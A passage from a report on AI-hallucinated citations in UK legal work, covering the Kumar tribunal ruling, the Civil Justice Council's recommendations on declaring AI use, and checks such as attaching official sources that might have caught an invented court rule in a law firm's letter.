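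Kumar used AI to draft his formal answer to the SRA's allegations. The SRA's barrister found quotations and citations in it that did not support his legal points. In his reply, Kumar admitted using AI, but he had drafted the reply with AI too, and it contained more false material. He told the tribunal that he lacked the expertise to verify the output and that *Ayinde* did not directly apply to him because he was not a solicitor.

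The tribunal rejected this. It held that he had broken the rule requiring submissions to be properly arguable, and called his culpability for the AI errors "very high". It said it would have struck him off for either the conviction or the AI material alone.

The second part of that statement will worry other lawyers, but it is a poor basis for predicting what might happen to the Pinsent Masons lawyers. Kumar was defending himself before his own disciplinary tribunal, which considered that he persistently lacked insight. The partner and the senior associate admitted their failings, and Mullen accepted that they had not meant to mislead him. The closest parallel is with the junior solicitor, who also used AI to answer a complaint about false AI material. But that solicitor was inexperienced and identified themselves to the SRA, and nobody has yet decided whether they were honest.

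### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

The Civil Justice Council, a statutory body that keeps the civil justice system under review, had started work on AI before this case. It agreed to set up a working group in January 2025, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, and published an interim report on 17 February 2026, a month before the date of the block transfer application.

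In that report, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, the working group proposed different treatment for argument and evidence:

- Statements of case, in which the parties formally set out their claims and defences, would need no AI declaration if they named the lawyer taking professional responsibility. The same would apply to skeleton arguments (written summaries of legal argument) and other advocacy documents.
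- For trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, or altered, strengthened or rephrased the witness's evidence.
- Experts would have to explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and identify the tools.

The working group treated evidence more strictly because a witness statement should be in the witness's own words, whereas a lawyer is already answerable for a legal argument. It avoided a general declaration partly because AI is becoming part of so many legal products that lawyers may struggle to tell when they have used it, and because declarations could lead to more questions and delay. Naming the tool might also suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software.

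The final report came out at the end of October and kept the main position. It makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The central one is a new practice direction, a set of instructions supplementing the Civil Procedure Rules, that would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy and responsibility when lawyers use AI, with guidance on sanctions. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) adds that regulators should consider joint guidance and make responsible AI use part of professional training.

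Under the final recommendations, witnesses of fact would themselves declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts would make a declaration if AI had generated or influenced the substance of their reports. The working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to identify their AI tools. It also decided against requiring parties to ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

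These are still only recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft the practice direction. The word "influenced" may cause difficulty, as lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* feared that it could cover even routine preparation and research. Some judges may act before the practice direction is drafted. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that one had already given experts an instruction in line with the report.

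### Whether these measures would have stopped the first letter

The SRA's notice explains hallucinations and warns supervisors about them, so it might have helped if the senior associate had read it before March. But *Ayinde* gave much the same warning in June 2025, and the firm's own AI policy also described the problem. To help, the notice would have had to reach people whom those documents had missed.

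The Civil Justice Council's proposals for witnesses and experts would not have covered the first letter, because it was correspondence. It is less clear whether the proposals for advocacy documents would have. In the interim report, the working group defined court documents as those created to be provided to the court, a definition that fits the letter. Its four categories of court documents do not mention letters, but one covers all "briefing documents" that lawyers use to present a client's case, which might include a letter arguing that the court has a particular power.

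Even then, the only requirement would have been to name the lawyer taking responsibility. The first letter named the senior associate as a contact for queries, but did not identify its author. Having to name someone might have led to a more careful reading of the argument, but it might equally have made no difference, since two supervisors approved the letter without checking it.

A witness declaration could have helped with Mullen's separate doubts about the rest of the application. If Anthony Cork had made one, the judge might not have needed to order him to court to confirm his statement. This assumes that the final rule covers statements for applications as well as trials.

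The foreign rules described in the interim report apply more directly to the mistake. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order in Pennsylvania requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a "paper filed with the Court" to disclose it, identify the AI-generated portions and certify that they have verified every citation to the law. New South Wales requires the author of written submissions prepared with AI to confirm in the text that all references, including those to legislation, exist and are accurate and relevant. Making either statement truthfully would have required someone to check the invented rule.

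However, both rules depend on the lawyer who signs knowing that AI was used. If the senior associate had signed the first letter, she could honestly have thought that it needed no certificate. The Upper Tribunal's new form avoids this problem because the lawyer must confirm every authority, whether or not anyone used AI. If the same statement had been required for letters that cite law, whoever signed this one would have had to confirm its authorities. A lawyer could still sign without checking, but would then be making a specific false statement, and that is a stronger deterrent than a general duty of accuracy.

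### Attaching the source

A firm could require staff to attach an official copy of any rule they quote. This would probably have stopped the first letter, since whoever fetched Rule 12.37(5) would have found a different rule. The best evidence for this is that when the junior solicitor pasted the real rule into the chat on 14 April, the AI tool reported that the quoted words were not there.

The experiment with ChatGPT users described earlier also supports requiring staff to attach the source, because participants who looked at the sources seldom accepted a wrong answer. But those participants had chosen to look, and staff forced to attach a page might not read it. The attachment would still give the supervisors and the judge a chance to notice the mismatch. The copy would also have to come from an official source, because a solicitor in a hurry could otherwise attach text produced by the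 AI tool.

The extra work is trivial for a letter with one important quotation. It would be a nuisance for a long argument with 50 authorities, so a firm might reasonably limit the requirement to legislation and direct quotations.

### Marking AI-assisted drafts

The supervisors would have learned from a label that AI had been used, which they did not know. But a label is useful only if the reader responds well to it, and general warnings about AI have performed poorly in experiments. The senior associate had not heard of hallucinations, and might have concluded from "prepared with AI" only that the junior solicitor had saved some time.

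The label would work better if it were attached to the quotation and described the missing check, for example "wording from the AI tool, not yet compared with the Rules". Ideally the software would add it automatically, since the junior solicitor left the tool's own caveat out of the email to the senior associate. Labels on whole documents are likely to lose their meaning as AI becomes part of ordinary word processing, the same reason the Civil Justice Council gave against a general declaration.

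### Automatic checks and recorded sign-off

Software could also have caught the false quotation in the first letter by comparing the quoted words with the text on legislation.gov.uk, which needs no AI. Mullen did much the same by hand when he searched the Rules for phrases from the letter. A program that only checked whether Rule 12.37(5) exists would have missed the problem, because the rule does exist.

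Removing the quotation marks could have defeated even that program if it looked for text between them. The letter set the invented rule apart in italics, so a useful checker would also have to examine indented and italic passages, or run on earlier drafts. A paraphrase would be even harder to catch, because the program would have to compare meanings. An AI model can attempt that, but GPT-5 raised many false alarms in the study of planted errors described earlier. A false alarm in a letter with one citation takes only a few minutes to check, but lawyers might start to ignore the alarms in a long brief.

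The law firm CMS recommends documented human review and sign-off for every AI-assisted court document, with AI research checked against authoritative sources. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) expects closer scrutiny of whether firms can show that they controlled their AI systems. Pinsent Masons already had written approvals from two supervisors, so a form recording only approval would have changed nothing, but a record of who had opened the source, and when, might have helped. There is still reason for caution, because Sullivan & Cromwell's compulsory checks and separate citation review did not prevent its errors.

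Attaching the source seems the most dependable of these measures for a short letter, because it works even if nobody admits to using AI or knows about hallucinations. None of the measures would have stopped the second letter. The provisions it cited were real, and although it had some hallucinated elements, its main fault was a false account of what the firm had done. Someone would have had to read the chats before the firm replied to the court to catch that. A firm could give that job to its compliance officer whenever a court questions a quotation, which should not happen often.
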